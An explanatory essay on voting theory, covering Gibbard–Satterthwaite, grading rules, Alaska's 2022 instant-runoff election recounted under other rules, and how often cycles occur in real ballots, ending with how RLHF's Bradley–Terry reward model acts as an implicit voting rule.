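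The political scientist Iain McLean defended IIA on these grounds, warning that dropping it leads to "gross manipulability". But a group can't fully prevent strategic voting without unacceptable sacrifices. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers rules that pick exactly one winner from any profile of rankings. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or in some profile a voter can get a winner she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

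Arrow's theorem can be used to prove that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and nobody can manipulate it, then it has a dictator. The proof uses the rule to build a group ranking. It compares x with y by having every voter move those two to the top of their ballot without changing their order, and whichever wins ranks higher. This ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so it has a dictator, and so does the original rule.

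The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count, but it doesn't show how often manipulation would succeed. It doesn't cover rules that leave some of the choice to chance, or cases where voters have single-peaked preferences. For those preferences, Moulin described a class of rules under which no voter gains by lying. Suppose three colleagues want their office at 18, 20 and 24 degrees and agree to use the median, 20. The one who wants 24 can't raise the result by asking for more. If they used the average instead, she could get 24 by asking for 34.

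### Grades instead of rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover procedures in which voters grade each option separately. Suppose they use the grades excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible, and the group ranks the options by their median grade:

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Good | Terrible |
| 2 | Terrible | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 3 | Poor | Terrible | Good |
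| Median | Poor | Good | Acceptable |

As rankings, these ballots form the three-voter cycle, but the medians give the order B, C, A. The order of A and B depends only on their own grades, so a version of IIA for grades holds. With an odd number of voters, three or more, median grading also meets versions of all Arrow's other conditions. Majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed from 2007 onward, refines the method by using the remaining grades to separate options with the same median. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover grading and said, "This changes the nature of voting."

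One drawback of grading is that it can overrule a majority even between two options. Voters 1 and 3 both grade A above B, but B has the higher median and would beat A if C withdrew. Voter 1 could then make A win by grading B as terrible. Under majority rule, voters have no reason to misreport a preference between two options. Maskin objects to methods that use strength of preference partly because they lose this advantage.

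A deeper problem, raised by the philosopher Michael Morreau, is that people may use the same grades differently. Suppose voter 1 starts calling everything short of excellent poor. Her opinion of B hasn't changed, but her grade for B falls from good to poor, and so does B's median. C, her last choice, now wins. Balinski and Laraki insist that voters must share a language of grades. Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters' standards can differ widely enough, a list of grades contains no more information than a list of rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies again. Grading is therefore a more convincing solution for a panel of trained judges than for an electorate whose members have never compared their standards.

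### Measuring utility is not enough

Voters could go further and supply numbers for how much each option would benefit them. Sen proved in 1970 that this doesn't help unless the numbers are comparable between people. Suppose one voter gives x and y the values 80 and 20, and another gives them 51 and 50. If the numbers aren't comparable, the zero and unit of each voter's scale are arbitrary. Subtracting 20 from the first voter's numbers and dividing by 60 gives 1 and 0, and so does subtracting 50 from the second voter's numbers. If the group must compare x and y without looking at other options, it can learn only that x is better for each voter, which it could have learned from their rankings.

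Many more procedures become possible when utilities can be compared between people. Suppose policy X gives three people utilities of 9, 9 and 1, while policy Y gives them 6, 6 and 5. A utilitarian adds these up and prefers X, by 19 to 17. This assumes that one more unit of utility means the same for each person. Rawls's difference principle, as economists usually apply it, ranks policies by the utility of the worst-off person, which puts Y ahead by 5 to 1. This requires comparing only how well off people are, not the size of their gains and losses.

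A voting procedure that uses strength of preference needs a way to measure it. Maskin points out that we can test whether a person prefers x to y by offering both and seeing which they take, but there is no such test for how much they prefer it. Economists can ask people to choose between lotteries, but their choices also reflect their attitude to risk, which has little to do with whether one candidate should beat another.

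## Alaska's 2022 special election under different counting rules

Alaska held its first statewide election by instant runoff on 16 August 2022, to fill the US House seat of Don Young, who had died in office. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, ran against two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin. Peltola won, although more voters ranked Begich above her than ranked her above Begich.

The state published a record of every ballot, so anyone can count them again under another rule. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, and Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, worked through that record independently and arrived at the same figures:

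| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Nobody had a majority of first choices on the 188,582 ballots, so Begich, who had the fewest, was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,053 passed to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola. The other 11,290 named no second choice and dropped out of the count. Peltola then beat Palin by 5,240 votes, 91,266 to 86,026. She had 51.5% of the ballots still in the count, but 48.4% of all ballots cast.

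The 11,290 ballots that dropped out exceeded the margin between the two finalists, so those voters could in principle have changed the result. But at least 8,266 of them, or 73%, would have had to prefer Palin. Among Begich's voters who named a second choice, only 64% chose her.

### Counting the ballots again

The official count used the second choices of Begich's supporters and nobody else's. Yet 81,456 of the people who voted for Peltola or Palin had put Begich second. Pairwise majority takes these rankings into account:

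| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 | 37,599 |
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 8,408 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 5,240 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner, and Palin lost to both of her rivals head to head. Begich's lead over Peltola leaves out the 21,272 people who ranked only Palin, but counting their preferences between the two probably would not have reversed it. About 70% of them would have had to prefer Peltola, while 90% of the Palin voters who ranked a second choice chose Begich.

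The Borda count needs an extra rule for the 56,309 ballots with only one name. The simplest is to give unranked candidates nothing. Another is to let the two of them share the single point for second place. Begich wins under both:

| Procedure | Peltola | Palin | Begich | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 75,799 | 58,973 | 53,810 | Peltola |
| Instant runoff, final round | 91,266 | 86,026 | Out | Peltola |
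| Borda count, nothing for unranked candidates | 170,717 | 149,644 | 189,076 | Begich |
| Borda count, unranked candidates share a point | 186,998 | 167,162.5 | 211,585.5 | Begich |
| Pairwise majority, contests won | 1 | 0 | 2 | Begich |

Under any scoring rule that gives unranked candidates no points, Peltola wins if a second place is worth less than about 0.35 of a first place, Begich wins if it is worth more, and Palin never wins.

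Clelland also considered approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Begich would have beaten Peltola if more than about 35% of the voters who ranked a second candidate had also voted for that candidate, assuming the share was the same in every group of voters. Clelland gives this threshold as 1.36 votes per ballot and thinks Peltola would probably have won, because voters in three-candidate races in St. Louis averaged only 1.1 or 1.2. But the 1.36 figure leaves out the three in ten Alaskan voters who ranked only one candidate. Including them lowers the threshold to about 1.25, so the contest would have been closer than Clelland suggests.

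Begich would have had a better chance under STAR voting, in which voters give each candidate 0 to 5 stars and the two with the highest totals go into a runoff decided by the same ballots. He would have won any runoff he reached. Clelland calculates that he would have been certain to reach it if the voters who ranked him second had given him an average of 1.88 stars.

### How Palin changed the winner

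If Palin had not run and voters had kept their other preferences, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451. Palin was therefore a spoiler, even though supporters of instant runoff often recommend it as a way to prevent spoilers.

Instant-runoff voting does prevent one kind of spoiler. When a minor candidate takes a few votes from a stronger one, the minor candidate is eliminated early and those votes transfer to the voters' next choices. But Palin had 5,163 more first-choice votes than Begich, so he was eliminated before her. Her ballots included those of 34,049 people who preferred Begich to Peltola, and when she lost, they could no longer transfer to him. Palin would also have been a spoiler under plurality, which elects Peltola from these ballots. Under pairwise majority or the Borda count, Begich wins whether Palin runs or not.

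Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) concerns changes in voters' rankings rather than withdrawals, and a small change to the Alaskan ballots shows that the state's procedure violates it too. Suppose 2,582 of the people who ranked the candidates Palin, Begich, Peltola had put Begich first and Palin second. Begich would have had 56,392 first choices to Palin's 56,391. Palin would have been eliminated, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by the same 87,859 to 79,451. The procedure would have reversed its ranking of Begich and Peltola even though no voter had changed their order of those two.

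Those 2,582 voters, 1.4% of the total, could therefore have got their second choice instead of their last by misreporting their first. Campaigners had assured people they could safely rank their favourite first and still have their second choice counted, Clelland points out, but this was untrue for Palin's supporters.

### Six thousand ballots

Graham-Squire and McCune found two stranger effects, each of which needs about 6,000 voters. In the first, 6,000 of the people who ranked only Palin decide that Peltola is the best candidate and vote Peltola, Palin. In the second, 6,000 of the people who ranked the candidates Palin, Begich, Peltola stay at home. Both changes look harmless to Peltola, and both make her lose:

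| | Actual ballots | 6,000 switch to Peltola | 6,000 stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola, first choices | 75,799 | 81,799 | 75,799 |
| Palin, first choices | 58,973 | 52,973 | 52,973 |
| Begich, first choices | 53,810 | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| First out | Begich | Palin | Palin |
| Final round | Peltola beats Palin, 91,266 to 86,026 | Begich beats Peltola, 87,859 to 85,451 | Begich beats Peltola, 81,859 to 79,451 |

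Voting theorists call the first effect a monotonicity paradox, in which gaining support without losing any causes a winner to be defeated. The second is a no-show paradox, in which a group of voters would get a better result by not voting.

Both follow from the same two margins. Palin led Begich by 5,163 first choices, and Begich led Peltola by 8,408 votes in their pairwise contest. If more than 5,163 voters leave Palin, she falls behind Begich and is eliminated. Each departing voter also cuts Begich's lead over Peltola by one, either by adding a vote for Peltola or by removing one from Begich. Peltola therefore loses if 5,164 to 8,407 voters leave. If fewer than 5,163 leave, Begich is still eliminated first, and if more than 8,408 leave, Peltola beats him.

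No campaign could have planned this without knowing the ballots in advance, so neither paradox is of much use for manipulating an election. The no-show paradox is still a serious objection to the rule. Palin supporters who liked Peltola least helped elect her by voting, because their votes kept Palin ahead of Begich.

### Burlington's three winners

Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one other American election in which instant runoff had rejected a Condorcet winner, the 2009 contest for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. The ballots there divide the rules even further. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, give the winners:

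| Procedure | Winner |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Kurt Wright, Republican |
| Instant runoff | Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent |
| Pairwise majority | Andy Montroll, Democrat |

A Condorcet winner who reaches the final round of an instant runoff always wins, because that round is a head-to-head contest. Such a candidate can therefore lose only by being eliminated earlier, as both Montroll and Begich were.

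After the election Burlington repealed instant runoff and, as Clelland recounts, went back to plurality. Plurality would not have prevented Montroll's defeat, since it would have elected Wright, whom a majority ranked below Montroll. The city's voters restored ranked ballots for council elections in 2021 and for mayoral elections in 2023.

### Would people have voted the same way?

All these recounts use the ballots as cast, and defenders of instant runoff can fairly object that people would vote differently under another rule. This objection is clearest for the Borda count. In August, Peltola's supporters could not hurt her by ranking Begich second, because instant runoff would count their second choice only if she was eliminated. Under the Borda count, each of the 47,407 who did so gave a point to her main rival. If 18,360 of them had left second place blank, and unranked candidates got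 nothing, Peltola would have won.

Ranking Palin second would have been riskier. If between 18,360 and 21,072 of these voters had done that, Peltola would have won, but if all of them had, Palin, their last choice, would have won.

The same trick fails under pairwise majority, because Peltola's supporters already rank her above Begich and can't add to her vote against him. If 18,800 of them moved Palin above Begich, they could create a cycle. But Condorcet advised setting aside the weakest majority in a cycle, and the winner would then be Begich or Palin, never Peltola. So the objection is strong against the Borda result and much weaker against the claim that a majority preferred Begich to Peltola.

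A second election that November gave some evidence of how quickly rankings can change. The same three candidates ran again, along with the Libertarian Chris Bye. Begich again went out before Palin, and Peltola beat Palin by 137,263 to 112,471. This time Peltola was also the Condorcet winner, with 55.4% against Begich. Clelland's figures show that party lines had hardened:

| | August | November |
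|---|---|---|
| Begich voters who ranked Peltola second | 29% | 12% |
| Peltola voters who ranked Begich second | 63% | 42% |
| Peltola voters who named no second choice | 31% | 51% |

Both elections used the same rule, so these figures can't show what another rule would have done. The August election had shown that switching to Begich would help Republican voters, and some observers expected Palin's supporters to do so to stop Peltola. But Begich again finished behind Palin.

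Candidates adapted better than voters did. In 2024, the Republicans who had come third and fourth in the primary withdrew, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *Begich leads in early results*. Without a strong rival from his own party, Begich beat Peltola by 51.3% to 48.7%, as the Juneau Empire's *Ranked choice voting repeal fails by 0.2%* reported. Parties also avoid spoilers this way under plurality, so the withdrawals show that politicians can work around the problem, not that instant runoff removes it.

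Another objection is that Begich would have been a weak winner. Fewer than three in ten voters ranked him first, and Graham-Squire and McCune expect that Peltola's supporters would have protested if he had won, since she had the most first choices. A candidate can get many second-place rankings by offending nobody. The ballots do not show whether the 34,049 people who ranked Begich behind Palin liked him or merely disliked Peltola more.

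The number of first choices a candidate gets depends on who else is running. Without Palin, Begich would have been the first choice of 87,859 voters, and in a two-candidate race a majority wins regardless of how enthusiastic its voters are.

Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that the election does not necessarily invalidate instant runoff. They blame a close contest with unusual politics, in which two Republicans, one of them famous and polarizing, split their party's vote. They add that, by Arrow's theorem, every rule based on rankings has weaknesses. Instant runoff, unlike plurality, never elects a candidate who would lose every pairwise contest. Palin was such a candidate, so she was bound to lose once she reached the final round.

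### Two attempts at repeal

Opponents of the new system first tried to repeal it in 2024 and lost by 743 votes, with 160,230 for repeal and 160,973 against, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Repeal Top Four Ranked Choice Voting Initiative (2024)*. A recount upheld the result, according to the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office (2024) in *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*.

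Their second attempt, in November 2026, coincided with a Senate race that seemed likely to discredit the system. Peltola was challenging Republican senator Dan Sullivan, and a second Dan Sullivan, from the town of Petersburg, was also on the ballot. The New York Times reported that Peltola's campaign had recruited spoiler candidates, including the second Sullivan. He, Peltola and the Democrats' Senate campaign committee denied it. The Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) describes state and federal criminal investigations into the allegations and notes that the Beacon had not verified the Times report.

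Whatever the investigators find, the second Sullivan did not change the winner on these ballots. The certified results of 23 November gave Peltola 50.14% of first choices and the senator 45.78%, a gap of about 12,500 votes. A candidate with more than half the first choices wins under plurality, instant runoff and pairwise majority, and still wins if any of the others withdraw. Confusion over the names could not have decided the race either. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reported 4,760 votes for the second Sullivan in a nearly complete count, so the senator would have lost even if all of them had been meant for him. The senator conceded on 24 November.

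On the day of the Senate vote, Alaskans rejected repeal by a much wider margin than in 2024. The unofficial count of 13 November was 53.52% against repeal and 46.48% in favour, a margin of 18,655 votes (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). With all votes counted, the result was 54% to 46%, according to *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026), a report for FairVote, a campaign group that supports ranked-choice voting.

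The measure would have brought back party primaries along with plurality voting. In 2022, a party primary would have left only one Republican to face Peltola. Based on the August ballots, Begich would have beaten her and Palin would have lost, so the seat would have depended on whether Republican primary voters chose Begich or Palin.

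## How often the procedure decides in real ballots

Alaska's August 2022 election attracted attention because the counting rule changed the winner, so it is a poor guide to how often that happens. Theorists have calculated how often there would be no Condorcet winner if people ranked the options at random, and other researchers have recounted thousands of real elections, with very different results.

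### If every ranking were equally likely

The usual calculation assumes that each voter picks a ranking independently, with all rankings equally likely. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula for three options and a very large electorate back to Guilbaud in 1952. The chance of a cycle is 5.6% with three voters, rises to 8.2% with 15 and levels off at 8.8%.

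Three pairwise contests have eight possible outcomes, of which six are orderly and two are cycles. In a large electorate, each orderly outcome has a probability of 15.2%, and each cycle only 4.4%. The two cycles together have a probability of 8.8%, rather than one in four, because the contests are not independent, as Harrison-Trainor (2020) points out in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*. Of the three rankings that put A above B (A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B), two also put A above C, so an option that beats one rival will probably beat the other.

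The chance grows quickly with the number of options:

| Options | No Condorcet winner | A cycle somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 25% | 47% |

With ten options, there is no Condorcet winner 49% of the time. The last two columns differ because A may beat B, C and D while those three form a cycle. A group that wants only a winner can ignore that cycle, but the cycle prevents majority votes from producing the full ranking that Arrow required.

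Maassen and Bezembinder's *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner* uses a method that makes the increase easy to understand. Each voter gives every option a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the options by score. Given A's scores, its contests with its rivals are independent, and A has the same chance p of winning each one. With n options, A beats all its rivals with probability pⁿ⁻¹. Only one option can be the Condorcet winner and all have the same chance, so the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is n times the average of pⁿ⁻¹ over A's possible scores.

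With a single voter, p is A's score, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of pⁿ⁻¹ is then 1/n, and the probability is 1, since one person always has a favourite. With many voters, high and low scores largely cancel out, so p is usually nearer to 1/2 and seldom close to 1, which makes a long run of victories rare. Going from five options to ten doubles the number of possible winners but cuts each one's chance from 15% to 5%.

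Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences*, proved that as the number of options n grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero at least roughly as fast as 1/n. His proof requires the number of voters to grow much faster than n⁴.

### What a common leaning does

Majority cycles can be more likely than they are with random rankings. If a third of a population holds each ranking in the three-voter cycle, any large sample of it will almost certainly cycle too. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, calculated the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner, which can be much lower than with random rankings. But Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman showed that, for three options and a large electorate, random rankings produce the most cycles of any population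 without a built-in majority cycle.

Most departures from randomness therefore make cycles rarer, and in a large electorate a small departure is enough to make them rare. Caizergues and colleagues consider voters who all start from one common ranking and deviate from it at random. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the top option in the common ranking is the Condorcet winner approaches 1. This happens because the effect of a shared leaning grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the effect of chance differences between them grows only in proportion to its square root.

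Alaska's ballots provide a test of the assumption of randomness. If the 188,582 voters had voted at random, a typical margin between two candidates would have been about 430 votes, but the closest of the three pairwise contests had a margin of 5,240.

### Thousands of elections and polls

Todd and Volić looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Contests | With a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average voters |
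|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

The American collection includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. The averages for the polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner. Only two of the 538 American contests lacked a Condorcet winner, whereas about 135 would have lacked one if every contest had had five candidates and voters had ranked them at random.

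The polls, which come from a free website for ranked voting, lacked a Condorcet winner 20 times as often as the Scottish elections. Their longer lists of options explain only part of this difference, since the polls average nine options and the Scottish elections average seven candidates.

The number of voters probably matters more. Suppose people in general prefer A to B by 55% to 45%. Among 33 voters, A would lead by about three votes on average, but chance typically shifts the margin by about six, so B may well win. Among 70,794 voters, A would lead by about 7,000 votes on average, and chance typically shifts the margin by only about 270. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* reports a simulation by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters preferred options close to their own position on a political map. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time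 with 50. A small group choosing from a long list can therefore have no Condorcet winner even if its members judge the options in similar terms.

Small groups also have more ties. If 32 people choose between two options by tossing coins, they tie 14% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an electorate of 70,794. One tie is enough to stop an option from being the Condorcet winner. With two voters, there is a Condorcet winner only if both have the same favourite, which happens one time in nine if they rank nine options at random. Some of the polls without a Condorcet winner must have had ties at the top and no cycle.

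Allowing voters to rank options as tied can make a Condorcet winner more or less likely. Maassen and Bezembinder calculated the chances for three options, assuming that all rankings, including those with ties, are equally likely. A lone voter has a single favourite only 69% of the time. But two voters produce a Condorcet winner 52% of the time, up from 33% without ties, because when one voter is indifferent between two options, the other voter's preference decides between them.

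### Close contests and blank spaces

Incomplete ballots can hide cycles. If all voters named only one candidate, the pairwise results would follow the order of first-place totals, which cannot cycle. But blank spaces can also let a cycle appear, as one of the two American examples shows.

In the 2022 election for the Oakland school board's District 4, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 256 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 599, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48. These margins come from the ballots in Fox and Bruyns (2025), *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*. Todd and Volić, who processed the ballots slightly differently, found the same cycle. Three in ten voters named only one candidate, including 3,740 who named only Resnick and so expressed no preference between Manigo and Hutchinson. If these Resnick voters had also ranked the other two, and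 at least 49 more had preferred Hutchinson than Manigo, he would have been the Condorcet winner.

Hutchinson won the seat by instant runoff after avoiding elimination by 37 first-place votes. If he had been eliminated instead of Manigo, Resnick would have won. Resnick would also have won under plurality.

The other American cycle occurred in a 2021 contest for Minneapolis city council. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. About 10,000 people voted, and they could rank only three of the five candidates. In both cycles, the margins were so small that a few votes could have changed who beat whom.

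Political elections also give voters a common scale on which to compare candidates, which tends to make their preferences single-peaked. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which voters' preferences fitted a left–right line only approximately, and more than 99% of those elections had a Condorcet winner. Results from real elections are similar, but they don't prove that voters think along one line, because any shared leaning in a large electorate would have much the same effect.

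### How often rules elect different people

Fox and Bruyns report that instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 1.1% of the elections in an earlier study, *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023). Alaska and Burlington are the only such cases that Todd and Volić discuss. If they are the only two among the 536 American contests with a Condorcet winner in Todd and Volić's data, the failure rate there is about 0.4%.

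Fox and Bruyns themselves applied five versions of the Borda count to 421 American elections, 419 of which had a Condorcet winner. The versions differ in how they space the points and what they do with blank spaces:

| Version | Points with six candidates | Candidates left off the ballot | Misses the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Share the remaining points | 3.1% |
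| Untreated | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Get nothing | 4.8% |
| Modified | As above, but a first choice earns only as many points as the voter ranks candidates | Get nothing | 5.5% |
| Quadratic | 16, 11, 7, 4, 2, 1 | Share the remaining points | 3.3% |
| Exponential | 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | Share the remaining points | 2.6% |

All five rules elected the same candidate in 384 elections, or 91%. The three that share out the remaining points agreed in nearly 96%. So the treatment of blank spaces mattered about as much as the spacing of the points.

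The 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president shows how all five can miss a Condorcet winner. Donovan Richards led Elizabeth Crowley by 192 first-place votes and beat her by 1,069 in their pairwise contest. Both easily beat the third candidate, Jimmy Van Bramer, Crowley by 66,046 votes and Richards by 60,329. The Borda count adds up support across contests, so Crowley's larger win over Van Bramer outweighed her loss to Richards.

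Fox and Bruyns cite a 2024 comparison by McCune and McCune of voting methods in American elections. Plurality and one version of the Borda count agreed least often of any pair, choosing the same winner about 76% of the time.

When an election has no Condorcet winner, the choice among established methods may not matter much. Todd and Volić compared three methods for resolving cycles in the 16 American and Scottish elections that lacked such a winner: minimax (which selects the candidate whose worst defeat is mildest), ranked pairs and the Schulze method. The three methods agreed on the winner in 14 elections, and minimax produced a tie in the other two. BallotRank, Todd and Volić's own method, chose the same winner as the others in only six.

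### Why simulations disagree more than ballots

Some simulations suggest that instant runoff and pairwise majority should pick different winners more often than they do in real elections. McCune and colleagues describe a model by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, who used survey data to place voters from each American state on a left-right line. The model drew four voters at random as candidates, ranked all four for every voter by distance, and repeated this 100,000 times per state. Condorcet winners were usually much closer to the median voter than instant-runoff winners, especially in polarized states.

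When McCune and colleagues added more realistic voters, including many who ranked only some of the candidates, the difference largely disappeared. A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose 40 voters favour a left candidate, 36 favour a right candidate and 24 favour a centrist, and the centrist's supporters split their second choices evenly between the other two. If everyone ranks all three, the centrist beats the left candidate head-to-head by 60 to 40 and the right candidate by 64 to 36. Instant runoff eliminates the centrist, who has the fewest first choices, and the left candidate wins by 52 to 48.

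Suppose that only a third of the voters on each wing name a second choice. The centrist then has 24 + 12 = 36 votes against the left-wing candidate's 40, and loses. The left-wing candidate is now the Condorcet winner too, so the two rules agree, although nobody has changed their mind about the candidates. Some of the agreement in real elections may therefore come from voters leaving preferences off their ballots.

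Instant runoff can also elect someone who does badly by other standards. In an example from McCune and Wilson (2026), *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, six voters rank the candidates A, B, C, eight rank them B, C, A, four C, A, B, and one C, B, A. Instant runoff eliminates C, and A then beats B 10 to 9, but A comes last in the Borda count. McCune and Wilson tried four definitions of the weakest of three candidates, and in most of their models instant runoff elected that candidate at most 5% of the time. In some polarized models, it elected the candidate furthest from the voters overall in more than 20% of elections. The weakest candidate is much less likely to win in a larger field, even though voting rules have more chances to disagree there, so they limited the study to three candidates.

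### Riker against the will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used voting theory to argue that "the will of the people" has no clear meaning. He reasoned that if reasonable rules elect different people from the same ballots, the result reflects the rule as well as the voters, and nobody can say which rule reveals what the people want. If majorities cycle, the result may depend on whoever controls the agenda. And because strategic votes look just like sincere ones, nobody can tell which elections were free of manipulation. Riker still valued elections for the more limited purpose of letting voters remove officials.

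Riker relied on history as well as theory. In 1958 he had argued that amendments to an agricultural spending bill formed a cycle in the US House of Representatives. Harrison-Trainor lists this case alongside later reports of cycles in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. Riker's book added other episodes, including the presidential election of 1860. Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), reexamined Riker's cases and argued that they don't establish cycles, because the evidence fits rankings without a cycle at least as well. He also argued that cycles are rare in practice and that reasonable voting rules usually agree.

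The old cases are hard to settle. Americans voted for a single candidate in 1860, so historians can only infer how they ranked the others. Votes in a legislature provide more evidence, but members may vote strategically, which also made it hard to reconstruct preferences in the choice between Berlin and Bonn. This uncertainty weakens Riker's argument more than Mackie's, since Riker needed the cases to show that cycles had changed history, but it does not prove that there were no cycles.

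Ranked ballots are better evidence, and they strongly support Mackie on the frequency of cycles. Of the 1,936 American, Scottish and Australian elections, only 16, or 0.8%, lacked a Condorcet winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes Gehrlein and Lepelley's review of 37 earlier studies, which concluded that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". However, the 1,936 elections had large electorates, while Riker's examples included legislatures with a few hundred members. The online polls suggest that cycles are more common in small groups. The counts also leave out cycles among the losers, so they don't show that majority preferences usually produce a complete ranking of the candidates.

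Riker's point about competing rules holds up better, because the choice between plurality and a version of the Borda count matters if they disagree in about a quarter of elections. Mackie's defenders can answer that the disagreement is a fault of plurality, which ignores most of the ballot, and doesn't show that voters lacked a collective preference. That is a good answer when one candidate beats each of the others head-to-head, as nearly always happens. But it relies on pairwise majority as the test of what voters want, and Saari, for one, would use the Borda count.

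Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose a way to choose between acceptable rules without letting an interested party decide. They split the voters at random into two groups, apply each rule to both, and pick the rule whose two rankings agree most. This favours rules that depend less on which people happened to vote. However, a consistent rule isn't necessarily right. One that always returned the same ranking would score perfectly, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat voters and options equally.

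Riker's more modest case for elections, that they let voters remove officials, has the same weakness he found in the will of the people. If a result loses its meaning because another voting rule would have changed it, the same is true of an official's removal. In Burlington, instant runoff kept the incumbent mayor in office, while plurality and pairwise majority would both have removed him.

His worry about what ballots don't show is harder to answer. Fox and Bruyns imagine that, in the last week of Alaska's campaign, 6,000 people who had planned to rank Peltola first and Palin second decided to vote for Palin alone. Peltola would then have won because she lost their support, and the published ballots would look exactly as they do now.

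Ballots also contain only the candidates who stood. A party that fears splitting its vote has good reason to keep a second candidate out, as Alaska's Republicans did in 2024. If only two candidates remain, all the usual rules elect the same one, and researchers count the election as one in which the procedure made no difference. Riker believed that losing politicians constantly look for a new issue or candidate that will divide the majority against them. Researchers can use ballots to find how often such a division changed the result, but not how often parties prevented one or who would have run under another rule.

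## The voting rule inside language-model training

Developers who train a language model on people's preferences have to combine conflicting judgements, as elections do. Unlike an election, which has a short list of candidates and a published counting rule, this training involves endless possible responses and a counting rule that is implicit in a statistical formula. Under ideal conditions, that formula ranks responses by the Borda count.

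The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model that has only learned to continue text from the internet may write repetitive or harmful responses. Nobody can write a complete specification of a good response, but people can usually say which of two responses they prefer, and RLHF turns these choices into a target for training. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described RLHF as the leading AI companies' main strategy for making models more capable and controllable.

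### From comparisons to scores

Developers first generate two responses to the same prompt and ask a person to pick the better one. They repeat this with many people and many prompts.

They then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives every response a single score. The standard way to connect scores with choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a person will choose y with probability

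σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model can then also score responses that nobody has compared.

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. Ideally, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but use the same formula to model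 people's choices.

### When people disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula suits a situation in which responses have one true quality and people judge it with some error. If 70% of the labels then favour y over z, y is probably better and the difference is hard to see. But the labels could look identical if they came from two groups of people who are each completely certain and want different things. Because the reward model gives each response only one score, fitting it settles the disagreement and so acts as a vote, even if nobody intended one.

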